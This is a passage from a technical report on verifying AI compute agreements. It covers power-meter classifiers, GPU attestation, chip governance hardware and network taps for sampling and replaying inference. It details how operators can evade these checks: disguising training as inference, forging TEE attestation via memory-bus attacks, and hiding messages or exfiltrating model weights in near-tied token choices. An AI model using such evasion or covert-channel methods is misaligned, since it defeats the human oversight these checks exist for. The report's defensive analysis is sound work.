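Operators can also weaken the signal by smoothing the power before it reaches the meter, but they have honest reasons to do this, so a flat reading is poor evidence of cheating. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating, and such swings can damage equipment on the grid. Their device combines electrical filters with batteries in the rack. In tests on a 10-kilowatt prototype, it turned a sudden drop into a gradual decline over tens of seconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI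 Power Spikes* describes software, already in use at the company, that fills short pauses in training with throwaway calculations.

In the simulations, filling the pauses with other work did not hide any runs from the tracker. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that one would remove the signal. They recommend metering the power between the battery and the GPUs, or metering the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are in the racks, the meters have to be there too, and the inspector would lose much of the convenience of a single meter on the building.

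### A probe on a single GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables feeding one NVIDIA H200 GPU and took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They tested seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and twenty-five non-AI workloads, one of which was the GPU sitting idle. They recorded each model doing each task, and each non-AI workload, ten times, for a total of 930 traces.

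Their classifier first determines whether a trace comes from AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models new to it, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Training stands out mainly because power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the GPU writes the model's new numbers to memory. A somewhat slower probe would also work, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

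They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded 680 more traces. The table gives the share of disguised training the classifier detected and the speed the operator lost. The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the seventeen models, and the speed losses come from four of them.

| Disguise | Caught with no disguises in the training data | Caught with the other three disguises in the training data | Loss of training speed |
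|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the model's update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing a light form of training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The last disguise was the hardest to detect, and a similar one was also the hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. It leaves only a very short update in a long stream of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that detects the dip in power during the update, which raised detection to 98–100%. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on the undisguised recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back. They also tested it only on a disguise that the operator had chosen without knowing about the rule.

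The 97% figure is strong evidence that a GPU's power supply carries the necessary information. It is weaker evidence about a working data center, since all the traces came from one GPU running one program at a time. The inference traces also covered only prompt processing, while a language model in ordinary use spends much of its time generating text.

We can also infer little from this result about a building's meter. The probe does not respond directly to changes slower than 34 Hz, while the tracker uses only frequencies below 2 Hz. A meter that takes two readings a second would miss the short dip that reveals training at the chip.

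### Training declared as simulation

Both studies compare hidden training with declared inference. A shared supercomputer spends much of its time on scientific simulation, so version B of the 8,000-GPU example is a more relevant test. In that version, the operator trains a model on 2,000 GPUs for 30 days and declares it as a simulation.

The amount of power alone would not show that the servers are training a model, since a large simulation can use as much. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* that a server with eight H100 GPUs draws about 1.8 kilowatts when idle and about 7.7 while training a large language model. The 250 servers in the hidden run would draw about 1.9 megawatts. In version A, where the operator declares them idle, the building's meter would read almost 1.5 megawatts more than the declaration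 implies.

In version B, the inspector would have to rely on the rhythm, but simulations can have a rhythm too. A weather model, for example, calculates the next few minutes of weather, exchanges results between neighboring regions and repeats this thousands of times. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate detectors on five simulated loads that resemble training but produce no trained model. One was a repeating non-AI program, and another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. The detectors flagged each of the five as training in at least 97% of recordings.

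The simulated non-AI program's signal was a slightly smoothed copy of the training signal, so it was almost certain to set off the detectors. The experiment doesn't establish how often real simulations look like this. In the main test, training was about 96 times as likely as declared inference to set off an alarm. But a simulation with the same rhythm as training would be about as likely as training to set one off, so the inspector couldn't tell from an alarm which of the two was running.

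The limited evidence on real simulations is mixed. Newkirk and colleagues found that training a language model produced sharp rises and falls, while training an image-recognition model produced a flat line, which they describe as also typical of physical simulation. If so, many simulations would not trigger the tracker, but neither would some training. However, their fastest readings were about two seconds apart, too slow to capture a rhythm of one cycle a second.

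An older study, *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020), measured scientific programs more closely, using one meter on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to record the rack's current 120 times a second. Copos and Peisert did the work between 2015 and 2017 to help administrators find users who were misusing the machine. They ran small benchmark programs that imitate scientific software. Of the ten they analyzed, they could reliably identify six when each ran alone, including three they identified perfectly. Some programs had distinctive power patterns, but others drew almost constant power and were easy to confuse.

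A shared machine runs many jobs at once, and their total power draw can vary greatly. The computers in Frontier, an American supercomputer, drew from about 2 to more than 20 megawatts in March 2023, according to *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025). Slow changes like these shouldn't interfere with the tracker, because it compares frequencies only within each 16-second piece, but other jobs whose power rises and falls rhythmically could. In version B, a 30% drop in the hidden run's power would amount to nearly 0.6 megawatts, or about 7.5% of what the center's servers draw when all are busy.

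None of the three studies measured a real mixture of jobs. Copos and Peisert combined separate recordings and found that accuracy fell as they added more programs. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several jobs on one meter, but all of them were AI jobs. One of their disguises reduced the main training run to as little as 20% of the load, slightly less than the hidden run's share in version B. The tracker still flagged every recording, but smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the load, and it may have responded to their rhythms instead. The result is weak evidence that the tracker could find one training run among simulation jobs.

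A probe at the chip looks more promising for version B, because it can detect the update at the end of a training step, and a simulation has no such update. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads included some building blocks of simulations, such as Fourier transforms and sparse matrix calculations, but each was a single routine running in a loop. A complete simulation combines many routines with pauses for communication, and some of those pauses might resemble an update. All four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises imitated inference, so they did not try to make training look like a simulation.

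For a shared supercomputer, meters on servers or racks would probably work better than either extreme. If some of the center's declared work is training, a meter on the building will record that work's power pattern every day, which may mask the hidden run. With a meter on each rack, the inspector could use the operator's job records to identify the machines that supposedly ran the simulation. The operator could then rerun the declared program on those machines while the inspector watched, and the inspector could compare the two power patterns. Copos and Peisert matched programs to earlier recordings in a similar way, though on ordinary processors and without anyone trying to deceive them. To pass, the hidden training would have to reproduce that simulation's power pattern for a month, and no published test shows how much this would slow the training.

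## Asking the chip to vouch for itself

A power meter can show that a server is busy, and perhaps that its work looks like training, but it can't identify the program. The chips that run the program hold better evidence, and many recent server chips can sign a statement about their own hardware and software, a process called attestation. Attestation works only if the operator can't extract the signing key.

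### How a GPU signs a report

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's software and messages they intercepted on a machine with H100 GPUs.

The procedure begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into each GPU. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

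When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware (its built-in software) before running it. It also calculates hashes, called measurements, of the firmware and settings. It mixes some of these with its secret to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key.

An inspector who wants a report first sends the GPU a long random number. The GPU includes the number in its report and signs the whole:

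```
report    = inspector's random number + hashes of firmware and settings
signature = sign(report) with the attestation key
```

The operator can't reuse last week's reply, because it contains last week's number. The inspector checks the signature, then follows a chain of five certificates from that GPU to NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate. The checking software uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the other certificates. Finally, it compares the hashes with the correct values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

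The GPU's report covers only part of the computer. NVIDIA's system also needs a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the computer's main operating system never has. Two current TEEs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a distant party checking a machine with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs checks both the GPU's report and the Intel processor's signed measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. The hardware also encrypts the links between the GPUs, so the protection can cover work that uses several GPUs at once. The H100 machine that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time.

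### What a valid reply proves

If both statements are valid and nobody has stolen a key, the inspector knows that a genuine processor and a genuine GPU started with known software and replied after the inspector chose the random number. The inspector cannot establish any of this from a job record.

But the GPU's report describes its firmware, driver and settings, not the user's program. A GPU training a forbidden model can return the same valid report as one forecasting the weather, so the report alone shouldn't change an inspector's estimate of which task the GPU is running. Evidence about the program has to come from the processor's statement. The inspector would need to approve everything in the virtual machine and make sure the virtual machine either blocks other programs or logs whatever it loads.

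An AI company that runs one program for weeks could probably use a list of approved programs. Such a list would cause the same trouble for a shared machine like LUMI as the restricted version of UNIX would have caused for research centers in the 1990s. Logging suits a shared machine better. Baker and colleagues envision chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, but they say it is still an unsolved problem to work out what a program did when its author has tried to obscure it.

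Approved software can also receive dishonest inputs. Suppose an agreement requires a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, and the testing program runs in a protected virtual machine. Attestation shows that the genuine program ran, but the company may have given it a weaker model than the one it sells. In its case for verification hardware, the think tank IFP argues that an auditor without access to a model can't be confident that a test result came from it. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system that extends attestation to properties of AI models, on Intel processors and H100 GPUs.

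A valid reply covers only the GPU that sent it, and only at the time it was sent. In the example center with 8,000 GPUs, the operator could return valid replies for 6,000 and say the other 2,000 are switched off. A GPU that replied correctly at nine could also be doing something else by ten. On the H100, switching protected mode on or off takes effect when the GPU resets, so an operator might answer, reset the GPU, train for some hours and reset it again before the next request.

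Requests at random times make this risky. Suppose the operator declares all 8,000 GPUs available, and secretly trains on 2,000 of them for 90% of the time. If the inspector sends requests to ten random GPUs a day, and a GPU in secret use can't give a valid reply in time, the chance of at least one failure is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.9)^10 ≈ 92% per day
```

The method does little against version A of the example, because an operator that has declared the 2,000 GPUs switched off has an excuse when they don't respond.

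The inspector also can't tell from a valid reply which building it came from. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists this as a gap in NVIDIA's system. An operator could answer from a spare GPU elsewhere unless the inspector keeps a list of every chip's identity and has seen where each one is.

Protected mode can even make ordinary monitoring harder. From the computer's main operating system, Gu and colleagues tried to read an H100's control registers, which hold settings and status information. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, but in protected mode only 0.02% did. NVIDIA designed protected mode to hide a customer's work from the operator, but it would also hide the operator's own work from a monitor outside the virtual machine, so the inspector's software would have to run inside. A classifier like Rahman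 and Tajdari's could then take its readings over an encrypted link, although Gu and colleagues found that a hostile operator could still reorder, repeat or drop some of the commands on that link.

### Whom the protected area keeps out

Trusted execution environments meet a commercial need. A hospital may want to process patient records on rented computers without letting their owner see the records. Attestation lets the hospital check the machine before sending anything.

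*Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (Akram, Giannakou and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the idea would work on supercomputers. With careful settings, AMD's SEV slowed most of the scientific programs by no more than 15%, although some calculations on networks took up to four times as long. Intel's older SGX, which protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine, made programs between 1.2 and 126 times slower, and the team judged it unsuitable. They left out GPUs because no commercial GPU had a protected area yet.

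Akram and colleagues treated the center's administrators as untrusted, which most of the supercomputer security work described earlier does not do. They also covered very simple physical attacks. They gave less weight to slow attacks, such as opening a server and removing soldered chips, because video cameras could watch for them.

That division of labor makes sense if the cameras belong to someone the customer trusts. But an inspected operator owns the building, and its cameras only add to its own records. Inspectors could install their own cameras, but a camera pointed at a rack may not show what a technician's hands are doing inside an open server. Akram and colleagues also trust the customer's operating system, but an operator that trains a secret model is its own customer and controls that system.

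According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model allows for an attacker who controls the computer's software, watches the traffic between the processor and the GPU, replaces firmware or removes the GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which would probably ruin the chip. Somebody with one GPU would hesitate to risk it, but a government with thousands can accept losing a few. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Each GPU has its own key, so one stolen key need not compromise the rest, provided that the inspector notices when several machines use the same key.

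Systems built on these chips tend to exclude the same attacks. *PAL\*M* assumes an attacker who controls the host computer, but leaves out physical attacks on the hardware, including swapping a GPU.

### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments. KU Leuven, in Belgium, announced Battering RAM, which it developed with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Researchers from the same two universities then extended WireTap to newer machines, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. All three attacks require access to the inside of the server.

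| Attack | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Under €50 | An insider could compromise it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Forged for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer (DDR5) memory | Under $1,000 | Forged for Intel SGX and TDX, which also let the attackers pass NVIDIA's GPU check |

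Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues kept costs surprisingly low by using secondhand parts and simple tools. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which would be an obstacle for a burglar but not for an operator.

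TEE.fail matters most to an inspector because it produced false attestations from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. The researchers also defeated the GPU check without a GPU's secret key. They forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let them run work on a GPU with no protection. An operator could similarly show an inspector forged evidence of an approved virtual machine that does not exist. With a list of which GPU belongs in which server, an inspector could detect a report borrowed from an unlisted GPU, but could detect one borrowed from another listed GPU only by requesting reports from both GPUs at once.

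The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers knew of no use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is limited reassurance, because KU Leuven warns that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. It mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to gain access to the server.

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protection still does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an additional encryption feature in some of its processors and urging customers to protect their machines physically.

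Relying on the operator for physical security is defensible when the operator is a company that rents out servers in a guarded building. Its customers mainly fear hackers and dishonest employees, and guards can keep many of them away from the hardware. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many applications use server TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, even though the TEEs depend on the operator for physical security. An inspector who used a TEE to check an operator would make the same mistake of relying on the operator to protect the hardware.

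Some of the affected services have since begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud center, or to accept only processors from a list of those known to be in safe places. Neither measure helps when the suspect is the center's own operator.

### The position in 2026

Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *Past the Perimeter*, a TU Graz talk from May 2026, described how Battering RAM also defeats the firmware defenses that chipmakers added after the same researchers' previous attack.

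AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, released in December 2025, for a different flaw that attackers need physical access to exploit. But software attacks also remain. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud company could use firmware it controls to read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports.

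There is less evidence about the GPUs themselves. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, but much of the system is proprietary, and they could not determine whether one of the six paths they studied between processor and GPU was secure. An inspector who relied on an H100's report would also be relying on parts of the design that outsiders have not been able to examine.

### Who certifies the certifier

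Even if nobody can break into a chip, its reports are only as trustworthy as its maker's certificate. Suppose a Chinese inspector checks an American center that uses chips from NVIDIA, an American company, and makes Cankaya's worst-case assumption that a government and its domestic companies act together. The US government could order NVIDIA to certify a key that exists only in a computer program. The program could then sign any report, and every step of the inspector's check would succeed.

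If an American inspector checks a Chinese center that uses NVIDIA chips, the certificate is more convincing because the operator has no influence over the company that issued it. But the operator has reason to worry that the chip contains a feature that serves the US government. If the center used Chinese chips, the American inspector would have the same problem as the Chinese inspector above. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in telemetry and US oversight. As more states do so, fewer chips will carry a certificate that an American inspector can trust.

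Besides supplying a false certificate, a maker could leave a hidden circuit in the chip that reveals the secret key to anyone who knows how to trigger it. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hidden circuits mainly in design and manufacturing, before either the operator or the inspector has seen the chip.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several techniques for checking chips, because no single one is enough, and applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most harm. In an inspection, these would presumably include the chip that holds the signing key. Because the industry is reluctant to let outsiders in, the paper also proposes having neutral authorities do the checking and sharing data in ways that protect manufacturers' secrets.

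*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how rival states could jointly oversee the production of a security chip. An international body, several states or both would test the chips, rather than the manufacturer. Each production line's chips would go to different testing sites at random, and a final sample would be fully imaged. To plant a hidden circuit, a state would have to tamper with factory equipment unnoticed, rig the random assignment so that the bad chips reach a testing site it controls, and hope that the final sample includes none of them or that the imaging misses the circuit.

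The sampling is the most convincing part. If 1% of the chips in a large batch are bad, a random sample of 300 chips for imaging would include at least one bad chip about 95% of the time. But someone would still have to recognize the bad chip from its scan, and Baker and colleagues count checking a scanned chip against its design among the problems that still need research.

### Hardware designed for inspection

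Better hardware could remove some of these weaknesses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that serious effort and purpose-built hardware could make data centers verifiable within a few years. The main proposals differ in how soon they could be ready and what they would add to telemetry.

One approach is to build governance functions into the AI chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing many copies of a small security block throughout the chip, so that disabling a few would not be enough to bypass the control. The blocks would let the chip work only with a signed license, and a fresh random number would stop the operator from reusing an old license. Existing factories could make the blocks from standard circuit parts, but the design is for the next generation of chips and cannot protect those already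 in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the lead time for new chips at two to five years.

A license permits a chip to run but doesn't show what it is running, so it would add little to the GPU readings. It would be useful for limiting unrecorded work. If an operator declared 2,000 GPUs idle for a month, the inspector could withhold their licenses, which would make version A of the hidden training run impossible as long as the blocks held. The operator would still get licenses for version B, in which it declares a simulation. Whoever issued the licenses could also switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

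A separate monitoring processor could be added without waiting for the AI chip's maker. The best-known design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. This would add much more to telemetry than a license would. The operator would find it hard to pass off a GPU holding a language model in its memory as one simulating the weather, and the operator's drivers and samplers would never handle the evidence.

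*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) estimates a lead time of one to three years for retrofitted devices, and says one version could be designed and tested in under two. That time counts from when the work is funded. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many verification technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and IFP called for public support for hardware research. Both sides would also have to accept the maker of the monitoring processor, but the processor could be much simpler than a GPU, which should make it easier to produce and test jointly.

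The third proposal is a tamper-responding enclosure. When someone breaks in, it erases the keys, as in the sensor protocol Brotz describes, or even destroys the chip. It would produce no telemetry except perhaps an alarm, but it would protect the keys that make other telemetry believable. Engineers still have to design suitable enclosures for servers. The lead time is probably close to that of the retrofitted processor, since FlexHEG designs include such an enclosure.

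False alarms could make the harsher version expensive. If each of 1,000 enclosures went off by mistake once in a hundred years, a center would lose about ten servers, or 80 GPUs, every year. Erasing the keys would cost far less, although an inspector would have to visit to install new ones.

An enclosure would also make existing chips more useful. Intel and AMD assume that somebody trustworthy controls physical access to the server, which is untrue in an inspected operator's building. That assumption would be closer to true if the server were in a housing that the operator could not open without destroying the keys. The housing would not stop software attacks like Fabricked, and the inspector would still have to decide whether to believe the maker's certificate.

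## Capturing traffic and recomputing samples of the work

An inspector who doubts the chipmaker's certificate can monitor the cables instead of the chips. Requests and data must enter a computing center and results must leave it, normally over a limited number of optical fibers at its edge. In June 2026, Cankaya described an inspection system built around those fibers in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

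The system uses a network tap, a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints passing traffic, to hash everything that enters or leaves. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to account for that traffic by replay, which means running the declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Each side needs to trust only its own digital chips. The parts they share are simple optical components that both can examine.

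### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a company runs a language model behind such a tap, and a customer asks the model to summarize a contract. The request arrives among thousands of others, along with file transfers and maintenance commands. The tap hashes all this traffic as one stream, in groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data), and later hashes the reply the same way. Cankaya wants the tap to be a fixed circuit that cannot interpret the contents, because a device without software gives a hacker very little to attack.

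The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator gets a copy of them and computes the same hashes from its own recording of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each side notes when a hash arrives. The tap doesn't send the time, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. The operator keeps the full data and a list of which hashes belong to which request. It can also give the inspector a public version of the list with general labels, such as "file download".

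Months later, the inspector happens to pick the hashes that cover the summary. The choice travels over a one-way optical link into a closed facility in the operator's building, and the operator supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the work. The facility holds at least three small computer clusters built from different parts. The operator trusts one, the inspector another, and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model and compares the result with the recorded reply. It then checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

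The clusters compare their verdicts, and the facility releases one only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes examined. Otherwise, it can list the hashes of the suspicious data. In either case, the customer's contract stays inside the facility.

If the operator can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, it fails the check. A replay that gives a different result is more ambiguous, like the other mismatches described earlier. If the clusters disagree, the check gives no verdict and the two sides have to investigate. A rigged cluster could send its owner one bit of information by causing a disagreement, so the two sides also need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

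The inspector's cluster needs fast chips to run large models, but nobody can fully examine a modern GPU. Cankaya therefore divides the task between two machines. A simple, carefully built computer keeps the recorded answer and passes only the question to a fast, untrusted machine. Since the fast machine never receives the recorded answer, a rigged GPU should be able to return it only by doing the calculation. An operator that had rigged the GPU might still try to hide the answer in the question, since the operator may control some of the requests.

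### The gateway at the edge of the center

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Jakub Kryś and three colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device, which would take the hashes. It would sit just inside the point where a center removes the encryption that protects internet traffic. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the device would hash it in that form and the operator would have to keep the keys.

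The inspector supplies the chip that computes the hashes, and the operator worries that this chip will leak secrets. The operator therefore supplies a second device, which receives the hashes and forwards them at times the hashing chip can't control. The inspector, in turn, worries that this device will alter the hashes. So that both sides can check, one optical splitter gives the operator a copy of what the hashing chip sent, and another gives the inspector's chip a copy of what the operator's device forwarded. A simple splitter is made of glass fibers fused together, so each side can inspect it with a microscope.

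The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the traffic. Every packet begins with a header, and the sender can choose the values of some header fields. For example, a computer that opens a connection typically picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits. A center that opened 1,000 connections a second could send out about 160 megabytes a day this way without changing the data the packets carry.

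A part of the gateway called an active warden overwrites these fields. It can't fill them all with predictable values, because an attacker who can guess some of them can hijack a connection. But whoever picked random values could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore produce the values by a joint coin flip. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before either reveals its choice. The warden then combines the two, writing a 1 wherever they differ:

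```
operator's number     1 0 1 1
inspector's number    0 1 1 0
combined              1 1 0 1
```

Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit to its number before it knew the other's. Both can use their splitters to check that the warden used the combined value. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait for them.

Timing can carry messages too, since a short gap between packets could mean 0 and a long gap 1. To prevent this, the gateway holds packets briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule. The order of packets from different connections is a bigger problem, because the operator controls all the outgoing traffic. The designers would fix how many packets each connection sends in each interval and in what order.

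One of the small channels that remain is for the operator to fake a hardware failure and break off a reply at a chosen point. Failure rates from Meta's training of a large model suggest that a center with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If a reply can stop at any of 8,000 places, each failure carries about 13 bits. The operator could therefore send roughly 1,250 bits a day, or about 150 characters of text, without raising the failure rate above normal.

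The operator also has to prevent others from recovering short records by guessing their contents and checking the guesses against the hashes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, typically drawn from a set of about 200,000. If a hash covered just one token in a standard wrapper, the token would be easy to find by guessing. The designers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

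Storage looks affordable. In the designers' worst case, a center with 100,000 GPUs sends every token in its own 200-byte wrapper and produces about 1,260 petabytes of text a year. Disks to hold that would cost about €22.5 million, which the designers estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a center.

### How many samples an inspector needs

Suppose that a share p of the records is false, the inspector picks k records at random, and a replay always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one is:

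```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.1%, k = 3,200:   1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%
```

As long as the inspector samples only a small part of the records, the number of samples needed hardly depends on how many records there are. The inspector needs no more samples from a center that answers a billion requests a day than from one that answers a million.

| Records checked | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
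|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A small share can still be a lot of computing. In a center with 200,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the work is 200 GPUs running all the time.

Checking 3,200 requests is cheap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, works through the case of a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with an average request of 6,000 tokens:

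```
2 × 100 billion × 6,000 tokens × 3,200 requests ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations
```

At the speed assumed in the 8,000-GPU example, one GPU could do this in less than three hours.

In version B of that example, a quarter of the declared GPU-hours are false. As with the sealed housings, ten random samples would have about a 94% chance of including at least one false one. With 3,200 samples, the chance would be 96% even if the operator had misused only one eight-GPU server.

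But the inspector has to choose the sampling unit carefully. If the hidden run is one job among 20,000 that month, a random sample of 3,200 jobs includes it only 16% of the time. Sampling the hashes of traffic could be even worse, because a training run that sends nothing out of the building leaves no hashes to sample. For version B, the inspector would need the operator to declare early what every GPU was doing, and would sample from that declaration. The formula then gives the chance of picking a false record, but the inspector still has to detect that it is false by replaying the work.

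### Small differences and the messages they can hide

Repeating a language model's work exactly is harder than it sounds. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the computer then draws one at random. The draws depend on a starting number called the seed, so an inspector who has the seed can repeat them. But computers also round the results of their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the numbers:

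```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A GPU splits each large sum among many circuits, and the split can change with the number of requests it is processing together. This can slightly change the result, which can alter the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, set to always take the most probable token, received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

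Their own method tolerates small differences. The inspector replays a reply with the recorded seed and measures how far each token fell short of the one the replay would have chosen. In their tests of honest systems, over 98% of tokens matched, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. About 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a cheaper version of the model, with its numbers rounded to 4 bits. The replay can process a finished reply all at once, which is three to five times faster than generating it token by token.

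An operator can hide messages in whatever variation the inspector tolerates. If "big" and "large" are almost tied as the model's next word, the operator can send "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much could escape this way. With their checks on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden messages could use less than 0.5% of the text's theoretical capacity, which would slow a thief down at least 200-fold. A token from that model can carry at most about 17 bits, so the leak is about 0.1 bit per token.

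The designers of the Secure Gateway Device use this figure to estimate the largest leak they expect:

```
200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second
1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits
8 × 10^12 ÷ 40 million = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days
```

A secretly trained model of one terabyte could thus leave the center in under three days, hidden in ordinary replies. This is a worst case in which every GPU is answering requests at full speed and the operator controls all the replies. If 6,000 GPUs in the smaller example center were serving a language model, the leak would be 1.2 million bits per second. A terabyte would then take about 77 days, which is still fast enough to matter for a treaty meant to last years.

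Rinberg and colleagues considered a different opponent, an intruder who has taken over one of an honest company's servers. They therefore assume a trustworthy log of every request, a secret random choice of what to check, and no other way for data to leave the building. An inspected operator's own log would not meet the first condition, but the gateway's hashes could. The inspector makes the random choice after the operator can no longer change the data.

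Newer tests suggest that the 0.1-bit figure should not be taken as exact. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match on honest servers, depending on the model. They also tried an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' rules would class as dangerous. It went off in almost every stream of honest replies and missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. The rules don't specify how to combine evidence from many replies, so this tests one way of using them.

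Their own test adds up weak evidence across replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic stays like the traffic used to set up the test. It caught the intruder without the seed every time, usually within 6 to 14 replies. But an operator would normally know the seed and could confine its messages to the closest ties. The test then caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 replies on one model, but on another it caught none at 0.030. At that rate, the center with 200,000 GPUs could still send out a terabyte in about eight days. Watching for longer than 250 replies won't help if the leak causes no more suspicious mismatches than honest work does.

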